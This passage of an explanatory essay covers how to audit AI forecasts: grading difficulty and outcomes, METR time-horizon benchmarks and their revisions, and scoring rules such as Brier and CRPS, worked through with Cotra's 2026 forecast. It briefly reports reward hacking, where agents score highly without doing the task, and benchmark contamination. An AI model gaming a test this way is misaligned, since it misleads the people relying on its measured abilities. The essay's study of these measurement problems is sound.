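Difficulty is also hard to judge after the event. Once people know that something happened, it tends to look predictable, so a grader may give a successful forecast a 3 when it deserved a 4. Karnofsky disagreed with such a change when Arb rescored one of Clarke's predictions to 3. Failures can look more far-fetched in hindsight than they did at the time. Spicer says none of Kokotajlo's predictions was especially bad, because every one he marked clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. He may be right, since harder claims fail more often, but hindsight could produce the same pattern.

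Evidence from when the forecasts were made would be better. One reader of the Kurzweil audit remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out in 1999, and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies with such notes would show how surprising each prediction was at the time. For new forecasts, an auditor can ask people to rate each one's difficulty before the outcomes are known.

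In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo thought he had been right about AI agents and assistants, and wrong about AI propaganda and about video games as a way to train agents. He said his claims about chip factories had not been quantitative enough to judge properly. He also said that he never expected every detail of the story to come true.

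Even with its loose grading, the record is impressive for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT. But it is much weaker evidence about scenarios in general, because people went back to this essay after it had turned out well and its author had gone on to lead *AI 2027*. A fairer test would take every year-by-year AI scenario posted on the same forum in 2021, including the forgotten ones.

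### An annual list and a forum archive

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, avoids this selection problem by grading all of its predictions. Since 2018 each edition has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. By the 2026 edition it had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The strict hit rate is 33/69, or 47.8%. Half credit for partials raises it to (33 + 6.5)/69, or 57.2%. Half credit makes a much bigger difference for the forecasts made in 2025, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. They score 20% without it and 45% with it.

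The authors grade themselves, but they print a reason for each verdict, so readers can disagree. Three of the hits on the scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, look generous:

- In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy with ten times fewer parameters. Google's MaxViT fell 1.35 percentage points short, with about five times fewer.
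- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the Billboard top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024. Their evidence was a song that they said had already done it, and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The next edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", although the authors say they never edit a forecast's wording.

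If all three became partials, the strict rate would fall to 43.5% and the half-credit rate to 55.1%. Some partials are questionable too. The authors gave a partial to the forecast that opposition to data centres would sway elections in 2026, but they graded it before the November vote, when an auditor should have left it open. That forecast now comes first in State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a selection of eleven forecasts that would give a very flattering picture if read on its own.

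HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* (2026) covers far more forecasts. It draws on 14,035 claims about technology and business, including AI, extracted from 670 prediction threads on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

| | State of AI Report | HN Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts graded | 69 | 5,807 |
| Forecasters | One team | Users of a forum |
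| Time to due date | About one year | From days to ten years or more |
| Fully right | 48% | 41% |
| With half credit for partials | 57% | 47% |

The archive's percentages leave out claims that the graders found unresolvable. By late November 2026, the site had graded 175 claims that weren't due until 2027 or later, marking 168 true and 7 false. This is the early-grading bias of "by" forecasts. It has little effect on the total so far, since counting only claims due by the end of 2025 lowers the total from 41% to 39%. But the forecasts for 2029 currently show a hit rate of 96%, with 3,876 claims still pending.

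The report's authors and the forum's users answered different questions over different periods, and neither record includes difficulty scores, so the seven-point gap in the table doesn't show that the report's authors are better forecasters. The report's correct forecasts range from an open-source model beating OpenAI's o1 to Nvidia's rivals failing to threaten Nvidia. The forum's include a prediction on 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later.

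### Agreement between graders, human and machine

Armstrong had two groups of volunteers grade Kurzweil's 172 statements for 2009. His own recruits rated 42% true or weakly true, and a group organised through the volunteering site Youtopia rated 30% that way. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, each recruit graded the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early didn't all grade the same ones. Random ordering can't remove differences in how lenient or knowledgeable the graders were. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as evidence that they were 86% accurate. Luu checked the same list and put the accuracy at 7%.

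Graders can disagree about which failure matters most, as two did over Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which argued that AI could match human researchers by 2027. *How did Leo do* (2026) called AI revenue the clearest miss, at $60 billion a year against a forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026. The grader softened the wording after a commenter objected that this was within a factor of two and that it wasn't yet April. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) instead identified the clearest miss as the forecast that open-source models would fade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

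Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models and paid crowd workers with human coders on text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. The models' alpha with the coders averaged 0.33, against 0.20 for the crowd workers. This is a reason to consider AI graders where the alternative is cheap human labour, but an alpha of 0.33 still means two-thirds as much disagreement as expected by chance.

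AI has made the work very cheap. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) spent about $58 to have OpenAI's GPT-5.1 review all 930 articles from the site's front pages in December 2015, along with their discussions. He chose the threads by a rule that didn't depend on later events. But he then asked the model to use hindsight to give awards and grades to particular commenters, so it could pick the comments that later events had made interesting.

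Extracting predictions from the same text can give different results each time. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same Asimov article several times, and it found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions. The later o1 model found 12 to 17. In a typical run, the system matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those the same correctness score as Arb, after Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's. In his test on Kokotajlo's essay, o3-mini found two predictions that Spicer had missed. It also merged separate claims, and it attached the year 2030 to a passage about 2024, then graded that prediction as if 2030 had already come.

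Those models are much weaker than today's, but the instructions also caused some of the problems. Spicer told the model to choose a reasonable year whenever the text gave none. The output could contain only a reworded prediction and a year, and the instructions explicitly ruled out a confidence figure. A better model following the same instructions would still invent dates and discard probabilities. The output should include the original sentence, leave missing fields blank and list the rejected claims, so that a person can check a random sample of both accepted and rejected claims.

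Difficulty is the score a language model is least suited to assign. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that these models learn from accounts written after an event as well as from reports at the time. If an auditor asks a model how surprising a claim was in 2021, its answer may draw on what people wrote after the result was known. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove them from its training, so an auditor who wants a model to rate difficulty needs one whose training data end before the forecast was made.

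## Establishing what happened when the measures change

After copying out a forecast's exact words, an auditor still has to find out what happened. For solar power in 2021, EIA could look up how much electricity the panels produced. The invented Test Q row was nearly as easy to complete, because the test stayed the same for 34 months and somebody kept running it. Few real AI benchmarks stay usable for that long, so the outcome is often the hardest part of a row to fill in.

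### Why a score can move when the AI hasn't

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The longest estimate at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Soon afterwards, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts about software already felt much too conservative.

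She added that she didn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement fit both almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and a result far above her 40 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and with so few failures, METR could hardly put an upper limit on the model's ability.

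A test can saturate at one success rate before another. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks left plenty of headroom at an 80% success rate. An auditor can use the 80% horizon for longer, but only to grade forecasts about the 80% horizon. Once a test is no longer useful at any success rate, researchers write a harder one, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

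Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability. If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can do well by remembering them. An agent may find a way to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Testers often discover these faults long after publishing a score, and by then an auditor may have used that score to grade a forecast.

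Results also depend on the testers' own setup. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, apparently because the model worked slightly better with the old software's prompts and tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, though that difference could be chance. Costa cites evidence that testing every system on one fixed computing budget can change their ranking, and that replacing the AI judge can change the marks for the same answers.

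### The gaps in the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, and concluded that the data couldn't support the forecast he had planned. He published an audit of the data instead. His record, which he closed on 12 August 2026, covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections. It includes 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the model files to themselves, and 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download. He wanted to relate training compute to time horizons, so he counted the systems for which the public has both numbers:

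| | Closed | Open-weight | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the record | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR 50% time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Costa's record has 43 compute estimates and 26 horizons, but only seven systems have both. The other 19 systems with horizons are all closed, and they include every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Anyone who fits a curve to the seven is using older models to make claims about newer ones whose compute only their developers know. If somebody predicted in 2024 that a model trained with a given amount of compute would reach a given horizon, none of the closed 2026 releases in the record can be used to check the prediction.

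Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme and only six from peer-reviewed publications. He measures this concentration by squaring each source's share and adding up the squares, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the record is less varied than one drawn equally from two sources. The 52 results match the 50% and 80% horizons of the 26 systems, counted separately. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so there are fewer than 52 independent results, and a flaw in METR's tasks would affect them all.

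Costa warns that these percentages describe a sample rather than a census, and he lists four systems he knows it leaves out. METR's share partly reflects his choice of its horizons as his main measure of ability. The overlap of seven is harder to attribute to his sampling, because he picked systems with this analysis in mind. Developers may have much fuller records, but outsiders can't check a forecast against them.

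### Linking two versions of a test

Benchmark linking puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale, using systems that testers have measured on both. Costa uses a straight line:

g(Y_new) = α + β g(Y_old) + ε

Y_old and Y_new are a system's scores on the two versions, g is a transformation such as a logarithm, and ε is random error. For time horizons, g is the base-2 logarithm, so an increase of 1 is a doubling. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so growth rates don't change. If β is greater than 1, the new version increases the ratios between horizons, so the same models appear to have improved faster.

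Costa found a slope of 1.206 between METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1, meaning that each doubling on the old scale becomes 1.206 doublings on the new one. Suppose a forecast of an eightfold rise in the longest horizon was exactly right on the old scale. Those three doublings become 3 × 1.206 = 3.618 on the new scale, a rise of 2^3.618, or about 12.3 times. An auditor who compares the forecast with the new chart will conclude that AI exceeded it by about half, although the difference comes entirely from the change in the test.

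The slope comes from just seven systems. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.021 to 1.390, so the eightfold rise could become anything from 8.4-fold to 18-fold. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, though they have wide error bars. He calculates that a reliable test for a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems as noisy and spread out as these.

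METR's own figures show the stretch in individual models. These are seven that it measured on both versions, with horizons in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
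| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old version and 61-fold on the new one. Fitting Costa's line to these seven pairs gives a slope of about 1.26. Costa's slope may differ because he used figures from August 2026, after METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.

METR says it revised the test to improve it. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. Many of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The added long tasks narrowed the error bars for the best models and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably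 have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 hardly moved from 196 days, but METR reused the earliest models' old scores instead of retesting them.

The old version already showed horizons growing about tenfold a year for models released since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days. Some readers still took the new version as evidence that AI progress had changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, announced that growth had risen from about threefold to tenfold a year, but most of that contrast came from starting the trend line later. Its author warned that METR's choice of tasks might be responsible, and checked the result against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Growth in that index had also sped up in 2024.

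The choice of transformation g can also change the answer. Costa compared six systems on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. With the logit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, it was 0.976, or almost no change in growth. The logit suits scores that can't go above 100%, but other transformations are reasonable too. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so it may not measure the same ability as MMLU.

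### Levels, rates and harder tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in those times would matter. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An auditor can therefore grade "horizons will double every seven months" with more confidence than "the horizon will reach 24 hours". The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time. It also didn't cover a change of tasks, which had just shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

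Even a reliable growth rate doesn't mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts of these two increases make very different claims, even if their rows contain the same multiple.

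METR released a harder set of tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Cotra made her forecast when METR was using the earlier tasks, so an auditor who grades it with the new ones needs a way to compare results across the two sets. Her forecast also remains open until the end of December.

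Models continue to improve on tasks with answers that a program can check, but METR found them weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that AI will "do research tasks lasting a day" could therefore be judged true or false depending on which of these tasks the auditor counts.

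### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks auditors now have better evidence than benchmarks in the figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI agents. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark trend implies 80% horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

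He estimated the six and nine hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them from METR's tests. He used a rule of thumb that every five-point gain on the index doubles the 80% horizon, which adds the kind of uncertain link Costa warns about.

The best reply to Naam is that the two sides may be measuring human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and says that its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would be much faster, and Naam accepts that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If the companies' estimates refer to their own experienced staff, a tenfold adjustment shrinks his gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to nine months of progress at the 131-day doubling time from METR's version 1.1. But a threefold difference would leave gaps of 11 and 14.

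Naam's choice of 80% success also makes the gap look large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably near two hours. Success in real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, presumably because many failures have little to do with length. If unclear instructions made 15% of tasks impossible, for example, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, so his 16-minute figure depends heavily on how well the adjustment works.

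OpenAI's figures for the same tasks also show fast improvement. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter to a third of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Naam may still be right that the 80% horizon grew slowly, since unclear instructions and missing context would limit it most.

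Company figures are no more stable than benchmarks, because nobody holds the tasks constant. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If a company moved from an even split between these tasks to 80% monitoring, its success rate would rise from 52% to 68% with the same agents. OpenAI has cautioned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate the improvement. The figures can also overstate it, because some work looks finished but needs substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

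The reply may explain much of the gap, but Naam's practical point still holds. A benchmark horizon of nine hours doesn't mean that a company can leave a day's work to an AI, and METR doesn't interpret it that way either. METR says that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR repeated the concern in its review of Anthropic's internal data, warning that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement.

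Naam goes too far when he uses the company data to call the forecasts wrong. The *AI 2027* chart he criticises uses a METR-style scale, as he says himself, and a forecast about benchmark tasks has to be graded on benchmark tasks. If *AI 2027* also predicted how much research AI would do inside a company, that prediction needs its own row, with company data as the outcome.

### Disputed, partial and unmeasurable outcomes

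An auditor should write down rules for outcomes that are hard to grade before looking any of them up. The first rule is to grade a forecast on the version of the test it names or, if it names none, on the version in use when the forecaster wrote it. Costa wants forecasters to state the version as one of six items reported with any dated forecast. If the old version is no longer running, the auditor can convert the new result but has to report the uncertainty this adds. With Costa's interval for the slope, a 12.3-fold rise on METR's newer scale could be anything from about 6-fold to 12-fold on the older one, so the auditor should record a forecast of "at least eightfold" as "undetermined".

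When METR fixed a calculation mistake in March 2026, the new figures were better estimates of what people had been forecasting, so they should replace the old ones. Results from a new set of tasks shouldn't overwrite an earlier outcome, because they measure something different. In either case, the auditor should keep a dated copy of every figure, because a forecast that "the published score will reach 80%" depends on what the test-keeper had published by the due date.

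When two sources disagree about an outcome, the auditor should first check whether they measured the same thing. This check resolves many disputes, including most of the one between Naam and the benchmarks. If the sources did measure the same thing and the verdict still depends on which one the auditor trusts, the auditor should include both verdicts in the table and calculate the overall score each way. If a forecaster ranks first under one set of verdicts and fourth under the other, neither rank is established.

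For a partial outcome, the auditor should record the number where there is one, because "74% against a threshold of 80%" is more informative than "partly right". Half credit is a particular problem when a forecast includes a probability. A 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Entering the outcome as 0.5 gives (0.70 − 0.5)² = 0.04, a lower error than if the event had fully happened. It's safer to score the forecast both ways and report 0.09 and 0.49, or their average of 0.29.

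Some outcomes can be only partly measured. If a test becomes unreliable above 16 hours and a model is clearly past that point, the auditor can enter "more than 16 hours". This settles a forecast of at least 10 hours but leaves one of at least 24 hours open. Other outcomes have no usable measurement, because nobody ran the test or because the forecaster never specified a measure. Those forecasts should stay in the total. If an audit of 40 forecasts finds 20 right, 12 wrong and 8 impossible to resolve, dropping the eight gives a hit rate of 62.5%. The true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the auditor should report that range.

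It also matters which forecasts end up without an outcome. If an audit of predictions about training compute kept only the rows in Costa's record with public figures, it would cover all 35 open-weight systems but only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and no closed system released in 2026.

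## Scoring forecasts that state probabilities or ranges

After filling in the outcomes, an auditor scores the forecasts. The right score depends on whether the forecaster gave a single probability, a range, or a probability for every possible value. Four scores cover these cases, and lower is better for all of them.

| Score | Formula | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (p − o)² | Events that happen or don't |
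| Logarithmic score | −log₂(probability given to what happened) | Rare events, where tiny probabilities matter |
| Interval score | (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the outcome) | Ranges such as "60% likely to be between 15 and 40" |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | A probability for every possible number or date |

In the first row, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. L and U are the ends of a range, and α is the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside that range. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range. F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome is x or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. An auditor averages each score over many forecasts.

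### Scoring a single probability

All four scores are proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Many sensible-looking scores are not. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and is scored on the plain distance between p and o, where lower is better. Her expected score is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so she gets her best expected score by stating p = 1. With the Brier score, she expects 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7.

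The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when forecasters give very small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it a 5% chance and another gave it 0.5%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.99, but their logarithmic scores are 4.3 and 7.6. An auditor who cares about the difference between a 5% and a 0.5% chance of disaster should therefore use the logarithmic score.

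Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score and can never recover. The organisers of FluSight, a flu-forecasting contest, therefore capped the penalty at 10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that the cap made the score improper. Once the penalty reaches the cap, rounding a tiny probability down to zero doesn't increase it.

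Two proper scores can also rank the same people differently, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast ten events that all happened. Ann gave nine of them 99% and the tenth 1%, while Ben gave all ten 65%. Ann has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.123, but Ben has the better logarithmic score, 0.62 against 0.68, because the logarithmic score penalizes Ann's one large mistake more heavily. An auditor should choose the score before seeing the results, or report both.

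### Calibration, skill and the Metaculus record

To check calibration, an auditor groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group with how often the events happened. About 60% of outcomes should fall inside the 60% ranges. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 30% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, even though their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

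A skill score measures how much better a forecaster did than a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0. A negative value means the baseline did better.

The forecasting platform Metaculus reviewed its users' forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. It scored two ways of combining the forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes to correct for excessive caution. The skill columns in this table follow from the published scores:

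| | Yes-or-no: Brier score | Skill | Numbers and dates: CRPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 17% | 0.096 | 44% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 27% | 0.103 | 40% |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0% | 0.172 | 0% |

Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 for any probability between about 30% and 70%. It also simulated the 64 questions, assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and got a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The forecasts could therefore have been well calibrated on hard questions, though the simulation can't show that they were.

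The baselines were easy to beat. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline was to answer 50% every time. If only 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost as good as the Community Prediction. For numbers and dates, the baseline spread its probability evenly over the range that each question allowed. A very wide range makes that baseline worse and the forecasters look more skilful, so the 44% and the 17% aren't comparable.

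Metaculus also averaged each score over the whole time a question was open. The averages include forecasts made shortly before the answer was known, so the review doesn't show how accurate the users were several years ahead.

### Scoring ranges and full distributions

The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α for each unit of distance between the outcome and the range, where α is the probability the forecaster gives to outcomes outside the range. For a 60% range, α is 0.4, so the penalty is 5 per unit. A very wide range worsens the score every time, while a very narrow one often incurs the penalty. A forecaster gets the best expected score by setting the lower end where she sees a 20% chance of a lower outcome and the upper end where she sees a 20% chance of a higher one.

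The score depends on the scale. If a forecast range is 15 to 40 hours, outcomes of 7.5 and 80 hours both miss by a factor of two, because 7.5 is half the lower end and 80 is twice the upper end. Measured in hours, the first scores 62.5 and the second 225. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, where one unit is a doubling, both score 6.4. The logarithmic score is also the same in minutes as in hours, an advantage that *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes. A logarithmic scale suits quantities that grow by multiplying, such as time horizons and training compute, but it doesn't work for zero or negative numbers, so a forecast that the public's net opinion of AI will be between −10 and +8 points needs an ordinary scale.

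The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores forecasts that give a full distribution. Metaculus explains that it equals the average Brier score over every possible cut-off. For example, a forecast of a time horizon implies a probability that the horizon will be at most 10 hours, at most 11 hours, and so on, and each of those is a yes-or-no forecast. If a forecaster gives a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome, so an auditor can compare people who gave distributions with people who gave only a best guess.

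The CRPS works less well for a forecaster who thinks, for example, that AI progress will either stall or explode, with almost no chance of anything in between. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* notes that the CRPS is best for outcomes near the forecast's median, however little probability the forecaster put there. This forecaster would score slightly better if progress landed between the two possibilities than if it landed in the middle of either one. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it uses only the probability given to the actual outcome.

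### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

The interval score suits Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours, so her 60% range was 15 to about 40 hours. On a base-2 log scale, the width of that range is log₂(40/15), or about 1.42 doublings.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. If 27 hours is still the longest reported figure on 31 December 2026, it will fall inside her range and her score will be 1.42. If METR instead reports a longest horizon of 60 hours by then, the outcome will be log₂(60/40) = 0.585 doublings above her range, and her score will be 1.42 + 5 × 0.585 = 4.34.

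Cotra's wording in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, makes the change of tasks less of an obstacle. She predicted the longest horizon *reported* by the end of the year, and wrote that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, which would change the mix somewhat. An auditor can therefore grade her on the published figure without converting it to the old scale. Her upper limit is harder to use. She described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, probably around 40 hours "in 'reality'". If METR reported only "more than 30 hours", the auditor couldn't calculate the interval score, but would still know that the horizon had exceeded 15 hours, an outcome she gave an 80% chance.

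The measurement is also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that its choice of tasks, for the set it was using in March, often caused an error of a factor of two in either direction. If that applied to a reading of 27 hours, the true horizon could be from 13.5 to 54 hours, and a score based on it could be as high as 3.6. One result inside the range is therefore weak evidence that Cotra set the range well.

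In March, Cotra called the forecast too conservative and guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on the kinds of software task METR uses, if anyone could measure it. She traced her error to a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year, although they had doubled about every three and a half months during 2025. She had also started counting from January, although the model that set her starting point of about five hours had come out in November.

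If the year ends at 27 hours, though, her January median will have been off by only 0.17 doublings, and the forecast she explained as a mistake will have been nearly right. A forecast of 100 hours would have been off by 1.9 doublings. The January and March forecasts need separate rows because the March one is about what agents can really do, whether or not METR can measure it.

In January, Cotra had also named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She gave each of the five easier ones about an 80% chance and each of the five harder ones about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August, with the help of two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Of the easier tasks, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. She said it was unclear whether AI could plan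 a child's party, and thought it was on track to make a coherent four-minute video. The only harder task she thought AI might have achieved was writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI had answered more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

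Ten forecasts are too few for a good test of calibration. If the five easier tasks were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see all five succeed 33% of the time, exactly four 41% of the time and exactly three 20% of the time. A single disputed verdict can also change the average score a lot. If all five easier tasks succeed and the four harder tasks other than the mathematics paper fail, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.04 with the paper counted as a failure and 0.10 with it counted as a success.

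### How fast trend forecasts go wrong

An auditor can't tell whether a score of 1.42 shows skill without comparing it with a baseline. The natural baseline for a time horizon comes from extrapolating its past trend, but the auditor also needs to know how wide a range to put around it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how quickly such extrapolations become inaccurate. They collected the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. For each year, they fitted a trend to the previous five annual changes and extended it up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 backtested forecasts.

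They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it moves by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m annual changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and the second from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 after one year, 10 after five years and 30 after ten. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the sum, so it is 2.9 times as large after five years as after one, and five times as large after ten.

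Errors in the real data grew at about this rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple model predicted. Fast or slow progress tended to persist from one year to the next, so the shocks cancelled out more slowly than independent ones would. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than the trends implied.

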